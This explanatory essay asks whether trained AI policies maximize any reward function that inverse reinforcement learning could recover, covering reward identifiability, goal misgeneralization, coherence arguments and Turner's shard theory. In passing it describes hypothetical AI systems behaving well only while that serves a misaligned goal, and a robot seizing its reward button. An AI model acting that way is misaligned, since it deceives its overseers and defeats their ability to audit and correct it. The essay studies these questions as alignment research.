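# Do Trained AI Policies Maximize Any Reward Function That Inverse Reinforcement Learning Could Recover?

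## What would it mean for a trained policy to maximize a reward function?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer a reward function that would account for observed behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward function, which gives each step of a system's behaviour a numerical score, and an algorithm adjusts the system (these days usually a neural network) until it earns a high total. Researchers typically apply IRL methods to human experts, such as drivers whose skill a car manufacturer would like to copy, but some have recently applied them to trained AI systems. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) offer IRL as a way to verify what language models "are truly trying to achieve".

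That hope assumes that the trained system maximizes something. But "the policy maximizes a reward" can mean several things, some much easier to establish than others.

### Markov decision processes

Reinforcement learning and inverse reinforcement learning both model the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states $S$; a set of actions $A$; a transition function $\tau$, which gives the probability of each next state after the agent acts; a distribution over starting states; a reward function $R(s,a,s')$, which assigns a number to taking action $a$ in state $s$ and landing in state $s'$; and a discount rate $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

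A policy, written $\pi$, gives the probability of each action in each state. A network that takes in a game screen and outputs a move is a policy, and so is a language model. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) treats the text so far as the state, the next token (a word or piece of a word) as the action, and appending that token to the text as the transition. This description lacks only a reward, which developers have to construct from data.

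A policy at work produces a trajectory, a chain of states and actions. The return of a trajectory is its discounted sum of rewards:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

In the plainest mathematical sense, a policy maximizes $R$ when no other policy has a higher expected return.

Suppose a robot is in a corridor of three squares, with a charger in the rightmost square. It can move left or right, and it stays in place if it moves into a wall. Entering the charger's square gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. All other moves give 0, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. From the leftmost square, moving right twice gives a return of 0.9, while bumping into the wall once first gives 0.81. The optimal policy is to move right from both the left and middle squares.

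The value of a single choice, written $Q^*(s,a)$, is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on. Going right is worth 1 in the middle square and 0.9 in the left-hand square, while going left is worth 0.81 in both.

The textbook definition of an optimal policy is slightly stricter than "highest expected return" because it requires a best action in every state. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a policy can reach the highest expected return while choosing badly in states it never visits. This difference matters to auditors because they are often concerned with states the policy has not yet visited.

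### The inverse problem and its behavioural models

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell first formally stated the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They had two uses in mind, learning a skill from an expert and finding out what reward a natural system optimizes. Skalse and Abate observe in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) that someone who only wants to imitate an expert need not care whether the inferred preferences are the expert's real ones, so long as the imitation improves. An audit of a trained network has to meet a stricter standard, because it aims to find out what the real preferences are.

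To infer a reward from behaviour, an observer needs an assumption about how reward produces behaviour. This assumption is called the behavioural model. Formally, it is a function that takes a reward and returns a policy, and IRL inverts it. Most of the literature uses one of three such models.

The oldest is optimality. The policy gives positive probability only to actions that maximize $Q^*(s,a)$. Read strictly, a single mistake rules a reward out.

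Boltzmann rationality is more forgiving. Every action has some probability, and better actions have more:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, Q^*(s,a)\right)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\left(\beta\, Q^*(s,a')\right)}$$

The parameter $\beta$ sets how sharply the policy favours good actions. When $\beta$ is near zero, the policy is close to random, and as $\beta$ grows, it approaches optimality. With $\beta = 10$, the robot goes right 87% of the time in the middle square and 71% of the time in the left-hand one, where a wrong move loses less reward.

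Maximum causal entropy puts the randomness into the objective itself. The policy maximizes reward plus a bonus for being unpredictable:

$$J^{\text{MCE}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \left(R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) + \alpha H(\pi(s_t))\right)\right]$$

Here $H$ is the Shannon entropy of the action probabilities, which measures how spread out they are, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. A policy of this kind is called soft-optimal. It has the same exponential form as the Boltzmann policy, with $1/\alpha$ in place of $\beta$, but the value of each action now includes future bonuses as well as future rewards. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the robot goes right 78% of the time in the middle square and 62% in the left-hand one. It takes longer on average to reach the charger than the Boltzmann robot does, because reaching the charger ends the episode and so ends the bonuses.

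So the same reward and noise setting yield different policies under Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy. Likewise, an observer who sees the robot go right 78% and 62% of the time will infer different rewards depending on which of the two models they assume.

Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the entropy bonus is attractive because it lets an observer treat a demonstrator's poor choices as random mistakes, so that no set of demonstrations is impossible under the model. This is sensible for people, who often make mistakes, but it can cause a problem with a trained network. If the network has a fixed habit that serves no goal, the fitting procedure can still succeed by treating the habit as noise or assigning extra reward to it.

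All three models take a reward as input, so their notation already assumes that one exists. Skalse and Abate build their analysis of errors in IRL on a "true underlying reward function", which some process turned into the observed policy. They study at length how much damage it does when the observer is wrong about that process, but their formalism cannot represent a policy that came from no reward at all. Even an agent with real preferences could fall outside it, since Skalse and Abate have elsewhere described natural preference structures that no reward function can express.

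### Training reward and recovered reward

Training a policy with a reward function does not guarantee that its behaviour maximizes that function. Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, call the difference between the training reward and the reward that perfect IRL would recover the "reward-result gap".

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives a toy example. An agent learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red, and the training reward is 1 for reaching a door. On those mazes, a reward of 1 for reaching something red would give the same score to everything the agent does, so training cannot favour one reward over the other. If the agent is then put in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, it may go to the doors or, just as competently,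 to the red objects.

The agent might also do neither and instead follow a contextual heuristic, a learned response to some feature of the situation, such as "turn towards red when red is in view, otherwise follow the left-hand wall". This could work well enough in the training mazes but might lead nowhere in particular in the new one. Hubinger and colleagues allow for this, since training selects whatever algorithm scores well, and that algorithm need not have an objective of its own. Once training stops, the training reward no longer affects the network's outputs, which depend on its weights and inputs.

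This distinction affects how to interpret an audit. Bou and colleagues first trained language models to be less toxic, using a toxicity classifier as the reward, and then inferred a reward from the results. Their audit succeeds if a fresh policy trained on the inferred reward behaves like one trained on the classifier. They take success as strong evidence of having recovered the model's "true training objective". They may be right, but the test shows only that training on the inferred reward produces similar behavior, which is the imitator's standard. It does not show whether the audited model itself pursues that reward in any further sense.

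### Three readings of "the policy maximizes R"

What could the further sense be? At least three claims go under the same words:

1. Fit: $R$ accounts for the behaviour already observed, given some behavioural model.
2. Prediction: $R$ forecasts behaviour in new situations, and does so more economically than a list of responses would.
3. Mechanism: the network represents $R$, or something close to it, and selects its actions by that representation.

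An IRL algorithm directly provides a reward function $R$ that fits the recorded behaviour. An auditor can then say that the record is consistent with $R$, use $R$ to summarize the record, and discard candidate rewards that the record contradicts. Fit doesn't justify a forecast, because any behaviour fits some reward. The robot's moves, for example, fit a reward for reaching the charger and a reward for reaching the right-hand end of the corridor equally well.

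The prediction reading separates these two. If we move the charger to the left-hand end, a reward for reaching the charger predicts that the robot will turn round, while a reward for reaching the right-hand end predicts that it won't. Simplicity matters because a long enough list of responses can match any record. The list "left square, go right; middle square, go right" makes no prediction for a corridor of ten squares, whereas either reward does. To be useful, a reward must also predict better than short rules such as "always go right", which is as simple as any reward function. A maximizer is a system for which some fixed and reasonably simple reward passes this test.

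In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) use a version of this reading to define goal-directedness. A system is goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that assuming it optimizes that function predicts its behaviour well. The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance". Their example is a mouse that can go left or right and reliably goes to the side with the cheese. They note that IRL is used to infer which goal a system has, while they measure how goal-directed it is.

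Trained policies tend to be only partly predictable as maximizers of a reward function. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied a one-step form of IRL to gpt-oss-20b, an open language model from OpenAI, as it moved through a small grid with a key, a locked door and a goal. The inferred values predicted 45.2% of the model's held-out moves when it reasoned first, and 29.2% when it had to answer at once. Guessing uniformly among four directions would score 25%, so the model was partly predictable as a maximizer of those values when it reasoned first, and barely predictable when it didn't.

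An auditor with a reward function that predicts a system's behaviour well can say what the system will probably do next and what observation would prove that claim wrong. However, those predictions may not extend to new conditions. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) considers the best case, in which the observer knows what the system is maximizing, and the system is optimal and understands the effects of its actions in its training environment. In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. In the data, the first succeeds for 40% of patients and the second for 60%. The AI then moves to patients whose blood pressure another drug holds fixed. Two causal models of the disease match the old data exactly but predict different results for these patients. Under one model, the first treatment succeeds for 20% and the second for 80%.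 Under the other, the first succeeds for 80% and the second for 40%. Past behaviour cannot show which model guides the AI, so the observer cannot say which treatment it will choose, despite knowing its goal.

Conversely, an observer can miss a goal that a system does have. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, point out that consistent failure may reflect a lack of ability rather than the lack of a goal, and that a system with a misaligned goal could behave well for as long as doing so served that goal. Behavioural experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal under strong assumptions, including perfect generalization and an experimenter free to design the environments, but Arghal and colleagues think those assumptions are unlikely to hold for language models.

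Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object to attempts to measure goal-directedness as a property of the system itself. Whether a mouse is pursuing this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger depends on how the observer divides up the options. They conclude that goal-directedness measures only the fit between a formal model and the system it models. This is a problem for anyone trying to identify a policy's one true goal, but less so for an auditor who wants to predict its behavior. Once the candidate reward, the rival list of habits and the test situations are fixed, the auditor can test whether the reward or the habits predict better.

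On the mechanism reading, whether a policy maximizes a reward function depends on how it works internally. Hubinger and colleagues count a system as an optimizer only if the algorithm it runs searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented within the system. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but isn't an optimizer, because the search was done by the person who designed it. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) has a looser requirement, that a goal be a representation that controls behaviour and steers it towards actions likely to achieve the goal.

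An auditor who could establish that a network computes its actions from an objective would know more than they could learn from its behaviour alone. Hubinger and colleagues argue that such a network should keep serving its objective when the environment changes. The auditor might also find an objective that the network has had no chance to act on. But even a network that represents a goal and plans towards it could plan so badly that its moves look close to random, so this mechanism does not guarantee that its behaviour will fit the objective.

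Showing that a network represents a reward and plans to maximize it is hard. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network trained on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets and a careless push can make the level unsolvable. The network had no built-in planner or model of the game. The researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read the network's internal activations, to decode whether the agent would later push a box off each square, and in which direction. The decoded pushes formed routes from boxes to targets, and the agent dropped routes that turned out to be blocked. By altering these representations, the researchers could steer the agent into forming and carrying out a different plan. This is good evidence of planning but more indirect evidence of a represented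 reward, because the probes decode only pushes and moves, and researchers still have to infer the standard by which the network prefers one route to another.

The intervention is necessary because a probe can decode information from a network even when that information doesn't govern what the network does. Okcu and colleagues found that editing highly decodable representations in gpt-oss-20b gave them only limited control over its next move, whereas transplanting reasoning text from another decision strongly redirected it. In three of the failures they examined, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction but walked into the wall anyway.

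## Can any behaviour be described as maximizing some reward?

Every policy maximizes some reward if any reward that fits the behaviour is allowed, and the proofs are only a few lines long. Saying that a policy maximizes a reward is therefore informative only when the observer limits which rewards are allowed.

### Rewards that fit any policy

Suppose a robot runs forever and earns a reward of 1 at every step, whatever it does. All its policies then have the same return, so all of them are optimal. Ng and Russell met this problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, when they worked out exactly which rewards make a given policy optimal. They considered rewards that depend only on the state, and wrote $a_1$ for the action that the policy takes. Their condition, which must hold for every other action $a$, is

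$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \succeq 0$$

Here $R$ lists the reward of each state, and $P_a$ is a table of the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under action $a$. The product $(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$ gives the return that the policy can expect from each state. So the policy's action must lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those that any other action leads to. When $R$ is constant, every state is equally valuable and the left-hand side is zero, whatever the policy. (In the corridor, where reaching the charger ends the episode, only a constant of zero has this effect. A reward of 1 per move would favour staying away from the charger.)

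Ng and Russell's remedy was to prefer, among the rewards that fit, one under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by as much as possible. This rules out constant rewards, but the preference comes from the researcher and nothing in the behaviour supports it.

Asking for a reward that singles out the observed policy doesn't help much either, because such a reward is easy to build. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, take any policy $\pi$ in any environment and define

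$$R(s,a,s') = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \pi(a \mid s) > 0 \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

No policy can earn more than zero under this reward, and $\pi$ earns exactly zero, so $\pi$ is optimal. If $\pi$ is deterministic, it is the only optimal policy, since any departure from it receives a negative reward. Leike and colleagues had earlier proved a version for policies with memory, using rewards that depend on the whole history. For example, a corridor robot that always drives left, even after it hits the wall, is optimal under a reward that penalizes going right.

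The reward here is the policy in different notation. To write it down, the observer must already know which actions the robot takes in every state. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, call the question of whether some reward makes a given policy optimal "rather trivial", at least for deterministic policies.

The construction is weaker for random policies. If $\pi$ gives every action some probability, the reward is zero everywhere, which is the constant reward again. This applies to language models, which normally give every token at least a tiny probability. But researchers usually model such policies as soft-optimal, meaning that they maximize reward plus a bonus for randomness. Under that model, an observer can find a reward that reproduces the policy's exact probabilities.

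### The log-policy reward

Under maximum causal entropy, the soft value $V(s)$ of a state is the most that a policy can expect from it, counting both rewards and entropy bonuses. Three equations tie it to the policy:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[V(s')\right]$$

$$V(s) = \alpha \log \sum_{a} \exp\left(Q(s,a)/\alpha\right)$$

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \exp\left(\left(Q(s,a) - V(s)\right)/\alpha\right)$$

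Now take any policy $\pi$ that gives every action some probability, and set $R(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s)$. Guess that the soft value of every state is zero. The future then drops out of the first equation, leaving $Q(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s)$, and the second becomes

$$V(s) = \alpha \log \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid s) = \alpha \log 1 = 0$$

So the guess is consistent, and the third equation gives $\exp(\log \pi(a \mid s)) = \pi(a \mid s)$, the policy we started with. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves that the equations have no other solution.

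This works because the reward cancels the entropy bonus on average when the policy is $\pi$. In any state, the bonus is the average of $-\alpha \log \pi(a \mid s)$ over the policy's own choices, and the reward is $\alpha \log \pi(a \mid s)$. A policy that chooses with different probabilities scores lower in each state by $\alpha$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its choices and those of $\pi$. This is a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, and it is zero only when they match.

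The corridor robot with $\alpha = 0.1$ went right 78% of the time in the middle square and 62% in the left-hand one. That policy came from a reward of 1 for reaching the charger. The log-policy reward is about −0.02 for going right in the middle square and −0.15 for going left, and in the left-hand square it is about −0.05 and −0.10. This reward has no term for reaching the charger, but it produces exactly the same policy.

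Many other rewards do too. Cao and colleagues show that an observer can choose any numbers $v(s)$ as the values of the states, and exactly one reward will then yield both those values and the observed policy:

$$R(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[v(s')\right]$$

Setting $v$ to zero everywhere gives the log-policy reward. Setting it to 1.02 in the middle square, 0.97 in the left-hand square and zero at the charger gives back the original reward, up to rounding. In a world with $n$ states, the observer can choose any $n$ values for $v$, whatever the behaviour.

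The log-policy reward has legitimate uses. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2025) treats it as a "pseudo-reward" for estimating how much better or worse a decision-maker would do under a different policy. In a fixed environment, every reward that fits the behaviour gives the same differences, so the estimate doesn't require knowing which reward is the true one. But the paper assumes that the decision-maker is soft-optimal for some reward. If the behaviour came from a habit, the calculation would measure only how closely another policy follows the habit.

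The derivation never used the transition function, so the log-policy reward makes the same choices optimal in the same states whatever the actions do. If someone rewired the corridor robot so that "right" moved it left, the log-policy reward would predict that it still chooses "right" 78% of the time in the middle square, while the charger reward would predict that its choices change. The two rewards are indistinguishable in the original corridor, but the log-policy reward gives the same predictions as a fixed list of responses.

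Comparing behaviour in two environments can therefore rule rewards out. Cao and colleagues prove that if an observer sees soft-optimal policies for the same reward in two environments whose dynamics or discount rates differ enough, the reward is determined up to an added constant. They also allow that no reward may fit both policies, and counting free parameters suggests that this is the usual case. With 100 states and four actions, a pair of policies has 600 free parameters (three probabilities per state in each policy), while a reward has 399, ignoring the constant. So almost every pair of policies fits no common reward, and finding a pair that does would be informative. That common reward could still be the log-policy reward, if the system behaves the same way in both environments.

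### The pacing robot

Whether a behaviour can be described as maximizing a reward depends heavily on what the reward is allowed to refer to, as a smaller example shows. A robot is in one of two rooms, A or B, and has two actions, "stay" and "switch". It always switches. What reward does it maximize?

Suppose first that the reward can depend only on which room the robot is in. If A pays 1 per step and B pays nothing, then with $\gamma = 0.9$ a robot that starts in A and stays there earns 10 in total. The pacing robot earns 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, which comes to about 5.3. In general, if A pays $r_A$ and B pays a smaller $r_B$, staying in A beats pacing by

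$$\frac{\gamma\,(r_A - r_B)}{1 - \gamma^2}$$

If every room gives the same reward, pacing ties with every other policy. So no reward that depends only on the room makes pacing uniquely optimal, and only a constant one makes it one of the optimal policies.

The claim that the robot maximizes a reward on rooms is false even if we treat the robot as noisy. From either room, the robot chooses whether to be in A or B next, and a reward on rooms makes A's advantage over B the same from both. A soft-optimal robot would therefore go to A with the same probability, say 70%, from either room. It would switch 70% of the time in B and 30% of the time in A, and the two switching rates would always add up to 100%. A robot whose rates add up to 100% could be soft-optimal for some reward on rooms, but one that switches 90% of the time in both rooms cannot be, however large or small the bonus for randomness.

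If the reward can depend on the action, a reward of 1 for "switch" and 0 for "stay" makes pacing uniquely optimal. So does a reward of 1 for ending a step in a different room from the one where the robot began it. The two rewards favour different behaviour if someone crosses the wires so that "stay" moves the robot and "switch" leaves it where it is. The robot should then keep choosing "switch" and stand still under the first reward, but start choosing "stay" under the second. The reward for changing rooms looks much more like a goal, because maximizing it requires the robot to find whatever means will keep it moving.

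The set of rewards the researcher allows therefore affects both what an IRL algorithm returns for the pacing robot and how a Bayesian test scores it.

### What Markov rewards cannot express

The rewards so far have all been Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. Any single deterministic policy is uniquely optimal under some Markov reward, but Markov rewards can't express every task. A designer might define a task for a reward-maximizing agent as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) finds tasks of each type that no Markov reward can express.

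One example is the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid. Four policies do this: always left, always right, always up and always down. A reward that makes all four policies optimal must make all four moves equally good in every square. That reward also makes it optimal to go left in one square and up in the next, which fails the task.

Skalse and Abate state the general rule. A set of policies is exactly the optimal set for some reward if and only if there is a list of permitted actions for each state, and the set contains every policy that sticks to the list. The rule has no way of saying "this action here, but only if that action there". It also means that no Markov reward makes a random mixture the unique optimum. If playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability is optimal, so is always playing rock. (This holds for plain optimality. With an entropy bonus, a constant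 reward makes the equal mixture the only optimum.)

As another case, suppose we would accept a robot that always stays in its current room or one that always switches between the two rooms, but not one that settles in a favourite room. A reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal must make "stay" and "switch" equally good in both rooms, so settling in A is optimal as well. Skalse and colleagues analyse a world almost exactly like this, with a random starting state and a discount rate of 0.5. Markov rewards can produce only 12 of the 24 possible rankings without ties of its four deterministic policies. The returns of the two settling policies always add up to 1.5 times the return of staying plus 0.5 times the return of switching, so staying and switching can never both have higher returns than both settling policies.

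Sets of acceptable policies that no reward can express are common, at least in small environments. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of policies in environments with a handful of states and actions, 200 for each configuration. For each set, they used a linear program that either finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. In nearly every configuration some sets were inexpressible, and the share of expressible sets fell as the policies in a set became less alike.

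None of this helps an observer who has watched a single deterministic policy, because some reward always fits such a policy. It would help someone who had trained many copies of a system and found that each one picked a direction and never switched. A single Markov reward would not explain that pattern if the copies could end up with any optimal policy.

These limits also depend on what the state includes. If the state records the robot's last move as well as its position, then a reward of 1 for repeating the last move expresses "always go in the same direction". A language model's state is the whole text so far, so a Markov reward can depend on everything in the conversation, and the restriction to Markov rewards excludes very little.

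Attitudes to risk show the same effect. Someone might prefer a guaranteed 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Skalse and Abate prove that, for discount rates of 0.5 or more, no Markov reward can express this caution about another Markov reward across all possible trajectories. They make an exception for tree-shaped environments, where rewards at the end of each branch can encode any attitude to risk. Text generation is one such environment, because every text extends exactly one shorter text.

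Skalse and Abate also consider instructions about what an agent could do, such as "you should always be able to return to the start state". In any one environment, a designer can list the states from which the agent can't return and penalize them. But a door that locks behind the robot in one building may open from both sides in another, so the list has to change with the building, and no single reward captures the instruction in every environment. Abel and colleagues similarly prove that a task defined as a set of acceptable policies can be expressible in each of several environments even when no single reward expresses it in all of them.

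One response to these limits is to allow richer objectives. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, lets a task consist of several rewards, each with a minimum that an acceptable policy must reach. In one of Abel and colleagues' examples, the agent has two states and two actions and should use each action in exactly one state, which no single reward can require. Miura uses two rewards. One gives 1 for each use of the second action and must reach a discounted total of at least 2, and the other gives −1 for each use and must reach at least −8. Together they keep the discounted number of uses between 2 and 8, which rules out agents that always or never use the second action. However, Miura also proves that with enough rewards this method can pick out any set of deterministic policies, provided that no policy in the set behaves the same as one outside it. An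 observer who allowed such objectives could therefore explain any collection of behaviour, and would again face the problem that Ng and Russell started with.

### Coherence and goal-directed behaviour

AI safety researchers have had much the same argument about utility functions. It concerns coherence theorems. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that anyone whose preferences over gambles meet certain consistency conditions will choose as if maximizing the expected value of some utility function. People who break the conditions can lose money for nothing. For example, someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a small fee for each swap and end up holding what they started with.

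Some have concluded from this that advanced AI systems will be goal-directed, because they presumably would not waste resources in such ways. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) explains "goal-directed" as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely.

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* summarizes an objection from Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, that coherence alone does not imply goal-directedness. Whatever an agent does, it could have a utility function that ranks that exact history above every other, so its behaviour is consistent with coherence. The pacing robot, for instance, maximizes a utility function that puts the history "A, B, A, B, ..." at the top. Coherence arguments therefore rule out no behaviour, not even behaviour that nobody would call goal-directed.

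Shah's argument is sound, and it uses the same trick as the reward that copies a policy. The usual reply is that the trick works only because the utility function may depend on anything, and that the theorems do constrain behaviour once we specify what the utility depends on. Suppose that switching rooms uses battery charge, and that the robot's utility is a fixed value for each room plus a term that increases with charge. If the robot paces, every two steps it is back in the same room with less charge, like the person who pays for three swaps and ends up with what they had at the start. It would do better to stay in whichever room it values more, so a robot that keeps pacing cannot be maximizing a utility function of that kind.

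Without a limit on what the utility or reward can refer to, the claim would have no content, even if we watched the robot in more situations. The construction by Skalse and colleagues covers a complete policy, including what the robot would do in states it never reaches.

A second way to make the claim that a policy maximizes some reward non-trivial is to require the reward to be simple, as the prediction reading does. This rules out the reward that copies the policy, because that reward needs an entry for every action in every state and so is as long as a full description of the behaviour.

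Simplicity doesn't settle every case. The reward "1 for choosing *switch*" is very short, but so is the rule "always switch", and the two make the same predictions. Describing the pacing robot as a maximizer of that reward is harmless but adds nothing to the rule. The reward for changing rooms is about as short, and it is more informative because it predicts what the robot will do when the wires are crossed.

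These replies don't refute Shah's conclusion, because he objected to an argument from coherence alone and they add assumptions about what an agent's utility depends on. Such assumptions are easy to defend for many real systems. For example, a delivery robot that wastes its battery is doing its job badly. They are harder to defend for an advanced AI system if all we know about it is that it is intelligent.

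Grace makes the weaker claim that coherence arguments imply a force towards goal-directed behaviour. This claim concerns how systems tend to change under pressure, so it is compatible with Shah's point that aimless or incompetent-looking behaviour is always logically consistent with some utility function. Whether trained networks are subject to such a force depends on which behaviour training rewards and what remains in the network afterwards.

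## Does training on reward produce a maximizer or a set of learned responses?

A reinforcement learning algorithm searches for a policy that earns a high return, but the standard rule for updating a network doesn't by itself imply that the resulting policy aims for a high return. A policy with that aim would give an IRL method a definite objective to recover. Researchers disagree about what the rule produces in practice.

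### The policy-gradient update

Developers commonly train language models and game-playing agents with policy-gradient methods. The policy acts, the algorithm scores the result, and in the simplest version the network's weights $\theta$ then change by

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, A(s,a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Moving the weights along the gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ makes the chosen action more likely in that state. The learning rate $\eta$ is a small constant. The advantage $A(s,a)$ measures how much better the action turned out than the policy's average from that state, so the update makes better-than-average actions more likely and worse ones less likely.

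Suppose a network chooses between going left and going right. It gives each action a number, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities with the exponential formula that Boltzmann policies use. Both logits start at 0, so each action has a probability of 0.50. The network goes right and receives a reward of 1, which we use as the advantage for simplicity. The gradient is 0.5 for the right-hand logit (1 minus the action's probability) and −0.5 for the left-hand one. With a learning rate of 0.1, the logits become 0.05 and −0.05, and the probability of going right rises to $1/(1+e^{-0.1})$, or about 0.525.

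A reward of 10 would have raised the probability to 0.73, and a reward of −1 would have lowered it to 0.475. The reward therefore sets the size and direction of the change. It isn't an input to the policy, and the calculation doesn't require the network to represent it.

The rule also gives no credit to actions that the policy never tries, however well they would have paid. And it can strengthen behaviour that earns nothing extra. If both actions always pay 1 and we keep using the raw reward as the advantage, every step makes the latest action more likely. These changes cancel out on average, but a particular run can still drift into a habit of going right. Since a constant reward makes every policy optimal, an observer could correctly call this habit optimal, even though it arose by luck. (Subtracting the average reward, as most algorithms do, makes the advantage zero and stops the drift.)

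In a real network the same weights affect behaviour in many situations, so an update in one situation changes what the network does in others. Take the agent that learned to navigate mazes in which every door was red. Suppose its log-odds of turning right are

$$w_{\text{red}}\, x_{\text{red}} + w_{\text{door}}\, x_{\text{door}}$$

where $x_{\text{red}}$ is 1 if there is something red on the right and −1 if it is on the left, and $x_{\text{door}}$ does the same for doors. If both weights start at zero, one rewarded right turn towards a red door raises each of them by 0.05, and they go on rising together for as long as all doors are red. Now put a red object on the right and a blue door on the left. The two terms cancel, and the agent goes each way half the time, however long it trained on a reward for reaching doors. If it had started with a slightly larger weight on red, it would favour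 the red object.

A reward function that gave equal weight to red things and doors would predict this behaviour, so an IRL method could recover something useful from it. However, the agent was not trained on that reward function.

### Turner's argument

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. Suppose someone presses a button that delivers reward whenever a robot puts trash in a can. When the reward arrives, the robot's network has been processing trash, cans and grippers, so the update strengthens those computations. The robot may later learn that the button causes reward, but in Turner's view this gives it no reason to seize the button, because its decisions depend on trash. Training would strengthen thoughts about reward only if the network already had them and they contributed to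 the rewarded action.

Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as a system that gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without reward. The trash robot would be a reward optimizer if it pressed the button and left the trash on the floor. Because the definition is based on choices, it doesn't require the network to represent reward internally.

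The essay makes three claims, which need different kinds of support.

Turner denies that a policy trained on reward maximizes reward by definition, and the maze arithmetic is enough to show that he is right. Some of the opposition to this claim may come from misunderstanding. Turner describes arguing with Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, after Bengio gave a talk presenting reinforcement learning as producing reward maximizers. A reader suggested that Bengio meant only that the training algorithm searches for high-reward policies, which is compatible with Turner's view. Turner replied that Bengio had made the stronger claim in his slides that trained policies would keep maximizing reward outside the situations they were trained in.

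Turner also thinks a reward function is usually better seen as a schedule of reinforcement that builds certain abilities than as a statement of how good each outcome is, which is how researchers often read it. His best example is reward shaping, in which designers add points for intermediate steps, such as moving closer to a charger, that nobody values for their own sake. His view seems too strong as a general rule, since the reward for winning a chess game does rank outcomes. But shaping does make the training reward harder to recover. The safest shaping terms have the same form as the $v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')]$ terms in Cao and colleagues' formula, so nobody could tell from watching the policy in that environment whether its designers had used them.

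The third claim is a prediction that training will not produce policies that primarily value reward. Theorems guarantee that some algorithms converge on a policy that maximizes reward, but they assume the algorithm takes account of every state and action. Turner points out that if these theorems applied to people, an intensely rewarding drug on the far side of the world would eventually compel everyone to travel there. Real agents don't try everything, and one that did would soon destroy itself. An agent that has never pressed its reward button has received no update towards pressing it.

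He also argues that a capable agent would avoid the button on purpose. If a robot cares about clearing trash and understands that pressing the button would teach it to care about the button, it can foresee that it would then clear less trash. This argument assumes that training has already produced an agent with stable goals and some understanding of its own training, so it does not apply to a network that has only simple habits.

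### Shard theory

Turner and Quintin Pope developed this picture into shard theory, which they first applied to human values. A shard is a group of learned computations that activates in certain situations and pushes behaviour towards something that past rewards reinforced. The trash robot might have one shard that responds to visible trash and another that responds to a low battery. The robot's behaviour depends on which shards the situation activates and how strongly.

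In shard theory, a shard can be more than a reflex because it can make use of planning, much as a person who loves dogs may plan a whole holiday around one. The theory is therefore compatible with a good deal of goal-directed behaviour, and conflicts only with the claim that a single ranking of outcomes must lie behind all of it.

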